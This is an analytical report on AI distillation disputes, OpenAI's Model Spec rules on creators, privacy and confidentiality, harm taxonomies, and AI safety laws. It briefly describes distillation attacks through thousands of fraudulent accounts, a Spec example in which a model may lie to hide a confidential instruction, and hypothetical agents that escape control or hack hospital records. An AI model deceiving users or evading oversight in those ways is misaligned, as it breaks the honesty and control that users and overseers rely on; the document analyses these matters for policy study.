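*Distillation* means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, engineers trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. Outsiders usually can't see these, so they send the teacher many prompts, save the replies and train the student to produce similar ones. *Distilling the arguments down*, a newsletter article about AI and copyright, describes how a Stanford group greatly improved a small model's reasoning with 1,000 examples from one of Google's models and 26 minutes of training.

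Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

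Anthropic still has Claude after others distill it, and Claude works as well as before. Sify's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI of stealing* observes that the distillers even paid for access. But Anthropic may lose its lead, because its rivals get similar abilities in much less time and at much lower cost. Only one company can be ahead, and a company that spent heavily to get there has a stake in staying there. The resulting loss of sales is hard to estimate. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it does not lose a sale when a Chinese customer chooses MiniMax, though it might lose customers elsewhere.

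The company puts more weight on danger to other people. It argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help build biological weapons. It also argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories get around American limits on exporting advanced chips. US agencies share some of this concern. In September 2026, three of them accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, according to MeriTalk.

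Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet its models are among the strongest in China. Anthropic's countermeasures may provide better evidence. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early signs that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the Chinese models depended heavily on Claude, their progress should slow, though tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

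Google's cloud division calls the practice theft of intellectual property, but Sokhansanj argues that the law of intellectual property does not fit it:

- Copyright protects a model's software, which distillers never see. It does not protect text that no human wrote.
- A patent covers a particular invention or method, and a distiller can imitate a model's answers without using either.
- A trade secret must be secret, and anyone with an account can read the answers.

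In his view, the clearest legal wrong is how the distillers gained access. Someone who keeps opening accounts under false names after a company has shut them out may be breaking computer fraud law. On this account, the distiller is like the intruder who naps in your bed. The company's complaint is about the entry, so it would stand even if the distilled model were useless. The voice actors make a similar complaint, that Lovo obtained their recordings by deceit.

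### The charge of inconsistency

Developers built their models from other people's writing, usually without asking. Sherman accuses OpenAI of hypocrisy for objecting when DeepSeek used its data without permission, after OpenAI had told authors and publishers that its own unauthorised use of their work did them no harm. When Anthropic made its accusations a year later, a Reddit user joked that the tables had turned (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Anthropic had by then agreed to settle with authors over pirated books.

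Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the US government is also inconsistent. In September 2026 its lawyers told the court in the OpenAI case that training on copyrighted text was "exceedingly transformative". About a week later its security agencies condemned the Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs.

One reply is that the two kinds of training have different purposes. Lee (2025), a law professor, told a US Senate committee that training a model on millions of works is highly transformative because it produces a new technology. A student model does the same job as its teacher. This is a fair distinction between a chatbot and a cookery book, but it protects developers only while their models do not compete with the works they were trained on. It would not help a developer that fine-tuned a model on one novelist's books to sell imitations.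 Guan proposes a similar test for distillation. Someone who clones a model to sell a direct substitute would need the developer's agreement or would pay royalties for about one to three years, while someone who adds a new function could use the outputs for free.

Another reply is that the distillers lied by opening fake accounts and broke an agreement, while scraping a public website involves no false identity. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* distinguishes an attack from ordinary use by the intent to extract a model's abilities in breach of the provider's terms. But Sherman notes that some of the scraping also broke websites' terms of service, and downloading pirated books is no better than opening a fake account. Several of the companies making this complaint cannot do so without hypocrisy, though a developer that had paid for its books and respected other companies' terms could.

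A developer can't consistently tell authors that they have lost nothing because they still have their books, and then count imitation of its own model as an injury when it still has the model. The charge of hypocrisy is fair on that point, but it doesn't settle who is right about distillation. A company that treated authors badly can still be the victim of fraud, and if copying from authors was wrong, copying from Claude may be wrong too.

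Developers have mostly avoided that contradiction in court by relying on their terms of service instead of intellectual property. *Distilling the arguments down* suggests they do this because claiming ownership of what distillers extract would help authors sue them. A developer would have to argue that something it owns passes from its model into the text and from there into another model, and authors make much the same argument about their books.

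However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If customers post Claude's answers on the web and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has made no agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic would then be in much the same position as a novelist whose style anyone may learn from the published books.

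## What developers' written rules tell models to refuse

A novelist may have no legal claim when a model imitates her style, but the company that built the model could still tell it not to. OpenAI (2025) puts instructions of this kind in its Model Spec, a long list of rules with short examples of good and bad answers. We can often work out from the examples whether a rule depends on somebody's loss, somebody's rights or the law.

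OpenAI has updated its Model Spec three times since the version of 27 October 2025, in December 2025 and in August and October 2026. Its summaries of the changes, in *Model Release Notes* and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mention no new wording on creators or privacy, though the updates also included smaller edits. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest text with the previous one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". So the October 2025 wording is probably still a good guide to the rules on creators and privacy.

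### Who can switch a rule off

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a *root-level* rule during a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a *system-level* rule. The lower levels include rules that OpenAI's business customers can change for their own products, and defaults that any user can change.

These levels matter to the novelist and the woman with the illness because neither takes part in the conversation. The rule against printing chapters would not protect the novelist if a reader could switch it off. OpenAI has put its rules on creators and privacy at root level.

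OpenAI also lists three goals behind the whole document: to release models that are useful to people, to prevent serious harm to users and others, and to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". A refusal to print song lyrics could therefore serve the third goal even if no songwriter loses anything, because it makes a lawsuit less likely.

### Creators

OpenAI requires its models to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while still trying to be helpful. In one of its two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain, and the model declines to give them in full but offers to analyse the song's themes. In the other, a user sends a link to a 2020 news article about COVID, and the model replies that it can't bypass paywalls but offers to look for information from around that time.

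Under OpenAI's rules, neither refusal depends on whether the songwriter or the newspaper would lose money. The model should refuse even a reader who would never have subscribed. The same rule would presumably stop it from reproducing a chapter of a copyrighted novel, although neither example is about a book.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, argues that the two examples, both of which OpenAI has the model refuse, differ in an important way. Its author found the full lyrics of "Ghostbusters" on Genius in five seconds, whereas a paywalled article is by definition not free at its source. By the but-for test, reciting the lyrics makes little difference to what the user can read, while getting round the paywall might cost the newspaper a subscription.

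OpenAI's rule seems to follow copyright law rather than protect publishers' income. Music publishers might still lose some income from licensed lyrics websites, but that does not explain the help the model offers in place of the newspaper article. A user who learns from ChatGPT what was known about COVID that week may have as little reason to subscribe as one who has read the article, so a rule meant to protect the newspaper's income would have to restrict that help too. Copyright law does not restrict it, because nobody owns the facts.

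The reference to the public domain also suggests a legal test. A song enters the public domain when its copyright ends, so under that test the model should refuse to recite a song that is still in copyright, even if it has earned nothing for decades.

The rule looks stricter than American law in one respect. OpenAI classes it with its rules on *restricted content*, which have no exception for informational or historical purposes. Fair use depends partly on the purpose of the copying, so a scholar who needs a song's full text to criticise it might have a good defence in court. We could read the rule more generously, since fair use infringes nobody's rights and so might not count as a failure to respect them. But the model would then have to decide within seconds whether a use is fair, which can take courts years, and the refusal in OpenAI's example doesn't take into account why the user wants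 the lyrics.

The rule covers only what the model gives to users, so it does not help a novelist who objects that OpenAI copied her book to train the model. In the Munich lyrics case, the judges held that a model which has memorised a song already contains a copy of it, so a developer could infringe copyright even if its model always followed this rule.

### Privacy

OpenAI's privacy rule requires the model to refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details "even if the information is available somewhere online", so being able to find them elsewhere is no excuse for providing them. In the earlier example of the free book, the equivalent would be to hold the model responsible even if a pirate website would have supplied the same readers.

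OpenAI's examples include several requests for phone numbers and other contact details.

| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The office phone number of the mayor of Toronto | Give it |
| The mayor's personal mobile number | Refuse |
| Contact details for estate agents in a Texas suburb | Give them |
| Home addresses, phone numbers and card details of a company's staff | Refuse |
| Whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5 | Refuse |
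| Names and phone numbers from an alumni directory that the user has uploaded | Put them in a spreadsheet |

A rule that classed all phone numbers as private could not produce these answers. Estate agents publish their numbers because they want strangers to call, while people expect the mayor's mobile number to stay with those she gave it to. OpenAI gives this expectation as its reason for protecting the mayor's number, and adds that whether information is private depends partly on context. This is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, though OpenAI doesn't set out her five parameters.

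Refusing the question about the first digit is the strictest example. If the model answered "no", the user would know hardly any more than before, and it is hard to see how anyone would be worse off. But a user who could get one such answer could keep asking. Nine questions are always enough to identify a digit, so 90 would reveal a ten-digit number. A rule consequentialist can therefore defend the refusal even though the first answer would be harmless.

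OpenAI also gives an unacceptable answer to the request about the company's staff. In it, the model proposes to collect employees' names from a professional networking site, guess their email addresses from a common pattern, and send test messages to see which bounce. It would then look up their homes on Chicago's property map. Much of this information is public or easy to guess, but OpenAI still treats the plan as a violation.

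In one version of the illness case, a model works out a diagnosis from a charity's website, a gardening forum and a staff page. None of OpenAI's examples involves an inferred illness, but a model that must not reveal sensitive facts found online, or assemble a list of home addresses from public sources, probably should not assemble a diagnosis either.

The privacy rule mentions harm only for public figures. The model should be able to share information about them that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". The rule protects the woman with the illness whether or not a disclosure would harm her, because she is a private individual and her diagnosis is sensitive.

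If she were instead a head of government and someone had leaked her diagnosis to a small website, it would not be generally public, and the model should not reveal it. Once every newspaper had reported it, whether the model should repeat it would depend on whether doing so was likely to cause harm. One more mention would probably make little difference, so the but-for argument that OpenAI rejects for private people may hold for public figures.

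### OpenAI's own secrets

Another root-level rule requires the model to protect confidential information belonging to its users, OpenAI's business customers and OpenAI itself. When it is unclear whether information from any of them is private, the model should usually treat it as confidential. Before sending private information to an outside party, it should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the disclosure fits the user's request. For example, a model that has analysed customer feedback for a company should remove identifying details before publishing a summary on the company's blog.

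These rules apply whether or not anyone would lose anything from a leak. In one of OpenAI's examples, the company has secretly told the model never to use the word "delve". OpenAI would lose very little if the secret got out, but the model should still refuse to confirm it, and may eventually have to lie if a user keeps finding cleverer ways to ask. OpenAI considers revealing information it has explicitly marked as confidential worse than telling a direct lie, although it expects such cases to be extremely rare.

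OpenAI's models often write out their reasoning before they answer. The company usually hides this text from users, partly because it may contain things the model should not say and partly "for competitive reasons". A competitor who read the reasoning could use it to train another model, although OpenAI would still have it. Hiding the reasoning protects OpenAI's lead, much as Anthropic tries to protect its own by blocking distillation.

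OpenAI has good reasons to keep its instructions confidential. For example, some of the instructions describe dangerous information that the model must not give out. But OpenAI evidently thinks a secret can deserve protection even when no one can point to a loss, and the woman with the illness could say the same about her diagnosis.

### Text that the user supplies

The alumni directory in the table falls under an exception that lets users ask the model to translate, summarise, reformat or otherwise transform restricted material they supply. They must supply the material itself, not just a title or a link, and the model must not add new forbidden material.

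OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that transforming material users already have adds very little risk of harm. It also points out that people can do many of these tasks with other tools. This reasoning is counterfactual, since OpenAI is comparing what happens if the model helps with what would happen if it refused.

The exception therefore rests on an argument that the privacy rule rejects. If the alumni directory is on a public website and a user asks the model to find the graduates' phone numbers there, the model should refuse, even though the user could open the page and read them. If the user downloads the directory and uploads it, the model should put the same numbers in a spreadsheet, and OpenAI would count a refusal as a mistake. Both users end up knowing the same things and the graduates are equally exposed, so a grader who considered only outcomes would score both answers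 the same.

A better defence of the exception rests on whether the model gives anyone new information, not on how much risk it adds. When the model reformats the directory, it returns information the user supplied, so nobody new learns a graduate's number. When it searches the web, it may tell the user something they did not know, which in Nissenbaum's terms is a new flow of information.

This defence is less convincing when a new format makes misuse easier. Graduates may have shared their numbers so that old friends could find them, but a telemarketer would want those numbers in a spreadsheet. Copying 5,000 entries by hand at 20 seconds each would take a person almost 28 hours. OpenAI can reply that ordinary software would also do the job quickly, which is true for a neatly formatted directory but less true for scanned pages in several layouts.

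The exception also works less well for creative work than for personal facts. Suppose a user uploads a chapter of a novel in English and asks for it in French. Copyright normally includes the right to authorise translations, and a novelist may earn a substantial part of her income from selling that right. A free French version could cost her a sale even if the user had paid for the original. If we ask only whether the user already had the original, we miss this loss.

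In such cases, OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have permission to supply what they upload, because its terms of use forbid them to violate other people's rights. Outside the model, it may also block particular requests or monitor accounts. This is a sensible division of labour, since a model usually can't tell whether the person uploading a chapter is a pirate or the novelist's translator. But it moves responsibility to users. Anthropic tries to do the same when it argues that users, not the company, cause Claude to produce lyrics. The judges in Munich held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's output, though the users in that case had only asked for lyrics, not supplied them.

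### Style, voice and likeness

The Spec's main list of limits, a section called "Stay in bounds", has no rule against writing in a living author's style. OpenAI describes the list as comprehensive for the time being and tells the model to refuse only when its instructions require it to, so the model should normally do what the list doesn't prohibit. This suggests that a model may write new stories in a living author's style.

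OpenAI's rule on creators leaves unclear whether a model may imitate a living author's style. The rule protects creators and their work as well as their intellectual property rights, so someone might think that producing a dozen imitations of an author fails to respect her. But copyright does not cover style, and both of OpenAI's examples are about access to existing text. Two graders could read the rule differently and give the same imitation opposite scores.

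Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI explains that it leaves some kinds of misuse, such as spam and scams, to its usage policies because they depend on what people do with a text after the model has written it, which the model can't see. The same explanation would fit many imitations of an author, since her clearest complaint arises when someone sells the imitation under her name, after the conversation is over. It would not fit imitations that readers generate for themselves and are content to read in place of her work, because the model's answer is then itself the substitute.

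Under a system-level OpenAI rule, a model that can speak should use only the preset voice that the user or business customer has chosen. It may change its tone, pace or vocabulary, but only as far as a human speaker could. The rule should stop the model from copying a singer's voice from a recording that a user uploads.

The rule would not have helped Scarlett Johansson, because the voice she objected to, Sky, was one of OpenAI's own. It might not have helped Bette Midler either, because the singer who imitated Midler for the car commercial was altering her own voice, and the rule allows the model to do roughly the same. OpenAI gives no reason for the rule, so we can't tell whether it is meant to protect the people imitated, listeners who might be fooled, or the company.

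The Spec is less specific about sexual images than we might expect after the Grok episode. A system-level rule forbids erotica in most contexts, along with depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity. In a comment on the rule, OpenAI says that it is considering allowing erotica for adults but would draw "a hard line" against potentially harmful uses like sexual deepfakes. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok produced would not count as erotica, and "Stay in bounds" doesn't mention them. X's later promise to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes fits those pictures better, because it applies even if the image isn't explicit and no one believes it is real.

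### Harm or illegality

OpenAI uses the term *hard rules* for rules that users and business customers can't override. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company says these are mostly prohibitions on actions that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority among instructions.

Printing a chapter of a novel does not cause a catastrophe, physically injure anyone or undermine the chain of command. If OpenAI's list of reasons is complete, OpenAI forbids printing the chapter because that may be illegal, not because it harms the novelist. The word "mostly" leaves room for other reasons, but OpenAI does not mention an author's lost income as one.

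The privacy rule is harder to explain in this way. Disclosing an address can lead to physical harm if a stalker is looking for it, but telling an idle stranger about a diagnosis usually does not. Telling the stranger is also not clearly illegal everywhere. In the United States, the woman would find it hard to sue if only one person were told. OpenAI still tells its models to refuse. Its rule protects something more like a right, based on what people can reasonably expect to keep private.

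Other parts of the Spec show that OpenAI is willing to forbid acts that may have no bad consequences:

- The volume of a sphere with a radius of one metre is a fact that anyone can look up. The model may calculate it for a user who asks about a spherical bomb out of curiosity, but not for one who says they want to build the bomb. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone with a stated illicit aim would implicitly endorse it.
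- A model that gives a mathematical proof 5 out of 5 when the student is called Mike must not give the identical proof 4.5 when the student is called Maria. OpenAI does not require anyone to show that the lower mark affected her.

The second example resembles the job seeker whom a company rejected for discriminatory reasons but who would have turned the job down anyway. So OpenAI doesn't object in general to rules against harmless wrongs. It could write one about imitation if it thought authors had a claim against being imitated.

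A rule that depends only on illegality may leave it unclear what the model should do until judges settle the law. Judge Stein had still not decided by mid-November 2026 whether OpenAI's use of books and newspapers was fair. OpenAI has the model refuse to recite lyrics in full, so it doesn't have to guess how courts in each country will treat them. The refusal denies some users an answer they were legally entitled to, but it protects songwriters even when a judge rules against them.

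No similar rule covers imitation, so the model has to rely on a general instruction to respect the law that applies where the user or business customer is. A realistic digital copy of a politician may be legal in one country and illegal in another. If Denmark's parliament passes the bill on deepfakes, the correct answer to a Danish user will change. When a local law requires the model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, OpenAI tells it to say what kind of material is missing and why, so users at least know that the restriction comes from their own country's law.

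Uncertainty may also favour the people most likely to sue. OpenAI's goal of avoiding legal trouble gives it a stronger reason to protect music publishers, who have lawyers and clear copyrights, than to protect an author whose complaint is about style. No direct evidence shows that OpenAI chose its examples this way. But a company that relied on legal risk alone would tend to protect people according to their chances in court, which may not match the strength of their moral claims.

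In the March article, OpenAI argues against replacing its rules with a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because people would then have no way to debate what a model should refuse. It also aims to make the Spec a complete list of the high-level policies that matter for testing, and has released tests based on its statements. This makes the lack of a rule on style more important, because critics can't debate an unwritten rule and testers can't check whether a model follows it.

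### The values added in October 2026

OpenAI's latest update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives its models more responsibility to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". The company has reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

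Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports how OpenAI defines the five values. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to affected people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms.

The emphasis on foreseeable consequences helps protect the woman with the illness. The stranger could tell her employer about the diagnosis, and the model has to account for that chance when it answers, even if he ends up doing nothing. The definition would protect her less if the model had good evidence that nothing would follow, for instance because the stranger lived on another continent and had no connection with her.

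Care could fill that gap. Doctors have a professional norm against revealing a patient's diagnosis to the curious, however harmless the listener seems. Many writers accept pastiche but condemn passing off work under another author's name. A model that followed these norms would write the new stories but refuse to attribute them to the author. That seems reasonable, although writers formed their norms before AI models could imitate them, and they may not agree on what the norms should be now.

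It is less clear how much a norm would protect someone outside the conversation. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has added *defaults* on following relevant social norms. In the March article, OpenAI used this word for starting points that users or business customers can override. If the word still means that, a user could tell the model to ignore a norm that protects an author, unless a hard rule also applied. The root-level privacy rule that the woman can rely on does not cover the author of an imitated style.

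The new examples may not help much with such cases either. Mowshowitz complains that many of them have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point to the same response, so they don't show what to do when considerations conflict. The older examples about creators have a similar weakness. Refusing to bypass a paywall respects the newspaper's rights, may preserve a sale and protects OpenAI from lawsuits. A request for a new story in a living author's style would be a more useful example, because the author might lose readers even if the story copied none of her sentences and broke no law.

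## How risk taxonomies and AI safety laws classify these harms

OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't make clear whether a model may imitate a living author. Developers can look for such gaps by comparing their rules with a risk taxonomy, but they will find this one only if the taxonomy lists imitation as a harm. Legislators also choose which harms to include when they decide which AI risks a company has to assess and report.

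### How researchers compile a taxonomy

Researchers usually work from published literature, reports of incidents, expert judgement or a mixture of these. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) relied on literature for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They searched an index of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", followed up citations and added reports from outside organisations. They discarded 38 items and kept 172. Two researchers recorded every harm each source described, and the team merged overlapping labels, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". When sources used different terms for the same harm, the team generally kept the one that other researchers cited most.

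The finished taxonomy has five types of harm: demeaning portrayals of social groups (representational harms), unfair distribution of resources (allocative harms), worse service for some groups, damage to relations between people, and damage to society. The method partly determined this result. The search phrases included "representational harm" and "allocative harm", but none referred to copyright or style. The team finished recording harms in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that a taxonomy can draw attention away from harms it leaves out.

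Taxonomies based on incident reports stay close to real events, but they miss events that nobody notices. The woman whose illness a model disclosed to a stranger would probably never appear in an incident database, because she doesn't know about the disclosure and the stranger has no reason to report it. Experts can imagine cases like hers and include them, but they may overlook whatever their own field has ignored.

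### Six schemes compared

Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation. Taken literally, this definition excludes the woman's case, because she experiences nothing. But their category of privacy violations includes unwanted flows of private information and inferences that go beyond what people chose to disclose. In one example, a retailer's software correctly inferred that a man's daughter was pregnant before he knew. Despite the definition, someone using the taxonomy as a checklist would therefore probably count the woman's case.

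The taxonomy treats creative work more narrowly. Its example of economic loss is a language model that exploits artists' ideas without strictly infringing copyright, which may make creative work less profitable. If a model imitates an author's style, the harm to her fits this category if she loses income, but otherwise has no obvious place in the taxonomy.

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a meta-review, combined 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). This gives it broad coverage, but it probably omits harms that earlier researchers missed. The repository treats a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, so something can count as a risk even if nobody would lose anything. It places the reproduction of human creativity under the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, a heading that fits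 the mass production of AI-written novels better than it fits one novelist's complaint that a model reproduced her chapter.

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to generative AI that lists intellectual property among 12 risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST warns that training on copyrighted material may not be fair use and that models may infringe copyright by reproducing works. Both warnings concern the owner's rights, whether or not the owner loses sales. NIST lists sexual deepfakes separately, under obscene and abusive content, and recognises that they can cause psychological and emotional harm.

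While NIST was drafting the guide, the American advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) objected that intellectual property risks differ from the others on the list and need different wording. The objection is reasonable because a critic who quotes a novel may be doing something lawful and useful. A developer that tried to reduce all copying, as it might try to reduce help with weapons, would block good uses too.

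Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark for testing chatbots that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has 12 categories of hazardous answer. Developers also use similar categories to label training data. An answer belongs in the intellectual property category only if it violates someone's rights. The privacy category covers sensitive, non-public information that could undermine a person's physical, digital or financial security. It clearly covers giving a stalker someone's home address, but it might not cover telling an idle stranger someone's diagnosis, because that may not threaten the person's security.

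The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed its framework for people who classify incident reports. It separates *tangible* harms, which an observer can verify, such as an injury or a financial loss, from *intangible* ones, such as a breach of privacy. Intangible harms still count, so a victim need not have lost anything measurable. But the framework requires an identifiable link between the AI system and the harm, which would be hard to show for an author who lost a few readers to thousands of AI-written books.

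*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) presents HARM66+, the most detailed of the six schemes, with 66 types of harm. Like Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, Khan and Prithula complain that researchers rarely define harm precisely. Their own definition, "any adverse effect or damage", is very broad and doesn't require a loss, but several of their headings, such as "loss of social privacy", "identity theft" and "personality theft", describe exposure and imitation as if something had been lost. They put intellectual property under economic and corporate harm, alongside lost business data, and classify this whole category as harm to systems rather than to individuals, so even a novelist's intellectual property complaint would count as harm to a system.

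Khan and Prithula also scored how 11 ethical theories would regard each of their 11 categories, and reported strong consensus on nine. This is weak evidence that the categories are right, because they assigned the scores themselves and their statistical test shows only that each category's average score is above zero. That result was almost guaranteed, since they never scored a theory as neutral.

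| Scheme | What it counts | Reproduction | Exposure | Imitation | Must the victim lose something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby taxonomy | Adverse lived experiences | No heading of its own | Privacy violation | Economic loss for style, violence for sexual images | Income for style, nothing for privacy |
| MIT repository | Possible unfortunate occurrences | Devaluation of human effort | Compromise of privacy | Devaluation for style, malicious use for sexual images | No |
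| NIST guide | Likelihood and size of bad consequences | Intellectual property | Data privacy | Abusive content for sexual images, no heading for style | No |
| MLCommons | Hazardous answers | Intellectual property | Privacy, if it threatens security | No heading for style | No, but privacy requires a danger |
| CSET | Tangible and intangible harms linked to AI | Tangible if it costs money | Intangible | Depends on the effect | No |
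| HARM66+ | Any adverse effect or damage | Economic and corporate harm | Loss or disclosure of privacy | "Personality theft" for likeness | No |

All six schemes can classify exposure as a harm, and most don't require it to have consequences. None has a heading for writing in a living author's style. Those that mention style do so mainly because imitation may reduce creative workers' income.

### Laws that count deaths and dollars

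Laws on severe AI risk use much narrower definitions. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage *catastrophic risk*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of "damage to, or loss of, property" in a single incident. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible".

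The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

New York's RAISE Act will apply California's test from 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats the words "damage to, or loss of, property" and the definition of property. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

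The first version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set the limits at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property", according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). An early draft of SB 53 used similar words, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Hochul signed amendments replacing the New York wording on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

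The difference may matter for copying. The Supreme Court observed in *Dowling* that someone who infringes a copyright violates the owner's rights but leaves the owner in possession of the copyright. Under the old wording, a lawyer could have argued that mass infringement damaged "rights in property". Under the new wording, the lawyer would have to show that infringement had damaged the copyright itself, perhaps by reducing its value.

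New York also shortened the list of crimes. The first version covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if a model acted without meaningful human intervention. Those crimes include copying computer data without permission when doing so wrongfully deprives the owner of more than $2,500 in economic value. The amended law names only theft and a few other crimes.

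### Whether mass copying or exposure could qualify

Suppose a model outputs whole novels for millions of users. A copyright is intangible property, so the novelists can meet the first requirement. The $1 billion threshold is harder to meet. If each book's author loses $400, as in the earlier example of the free copies, the model would have to reproduce more than 2.5 million books to pass it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement for copying exceeded that threshold, but it reflected the threat of statutory damages rather than actual losses.

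The losses would also come from millions of separate conversations. Neither law defines a "single incident", so a lawyer might argue that releasing the model was the incident. Even then, the claim would probably fail because printing a novel is not a cyberattack, and American law treats copyright infringement separately from theft.

Both laws also exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Published novels probably fall under this exclusion. The reasoning resembles the excuse that a pirate website would have supplied the book anyway. The exclusion makes sense for weapons, since a model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger, but for novels it would cover nearly all the copying that could reduce an author's sales.

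Exposure could more easily meet the requirement about conduct. If an AI agent broke into a hospital group's computers without anyone directing it, copied the records of 40 million patients and posted them online, that would be a cyberattack. But the hospitals would still have their records, and the diagnoses are not the patients' property. Unless the disclosures led to deaths or injuries, the attack would have to cause a billion dollars of property damage to qualify, and it is hard to see how it would. If the agent had deleted the records instead, the hospitals could at least count the cost of the lost files toward that total, even though many patients would rather have their records deleted and reconstructed than published.

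Copying is most likely to fall under these laws when it involves trade secrets. California's penal code treats certain unauthorised copying of a trade secret as theft, even if the owner keeps the original. If an unsupervised agent copied a chip company's confidential designs, and their value fell by more than $1 billion because competitors could now use them, the incident might well qualify, even though the company would still have every file. So these laws can cover a non-rival good if copying it reduces the value of someone's property by enough.

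When a thief copies a model's parameters, the developer still has a working model. Both laws count unauthorised access to those parameters as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The first version of New York's law would have counted the theft if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

### Fundamental rights in European law

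The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines a *serious incident* to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". *AI Act Incident Notification* points out that any one of these is enough. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money.

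The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both personal data and intellectual property, so in principle a disclosed diagnosis or a printed chapter could be part of a serious incident without causing any loss. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would make infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that rejects people by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

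One disclosure to one stranger would not meet this test, though a system that routinely revealed patients' diagnoses might. The part about property is less helpful to authors. The European Commission would treat damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, but a novelist can still sell and read her novel after a model has copied it.

The draft also quotes a broader definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. This definition explicitly includes breaches of laws protecting intellectual property and labour rights. An unlicensed copy of a song could therefore count as an incident under this definition even if nobody would have paid for the song. However, the OECD collects information about incidents and cannot fine anyone for failing to report one.

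The reporting duty in the draft guidance applies to *high-risk* systems, such as hiring systems. EU legislators have postponed the rules for many of these until December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents. For these models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a 15-day deadline for reporting infringements of fundamental rights.

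For sexual deepfakes, the EU has gone further than requiring reports. From 2 December 2026, an amendment prohibits companies from marketing AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and also prohibits using such systems (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator). As AKOS describes it, the ban depends on consent, not on what happens to the image, so it could apply to the man who makes a sexual image of a colleague, looks at it alone and deletes it.

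### The case for narrow thresholds

One good reason for legislators to limit laws on severe risk is that companies need to know what the law requires of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Officials can count deaths and estimate repair costs, but they would struggle to say when a million small intrusions on privacy amounted to a catastrophe.

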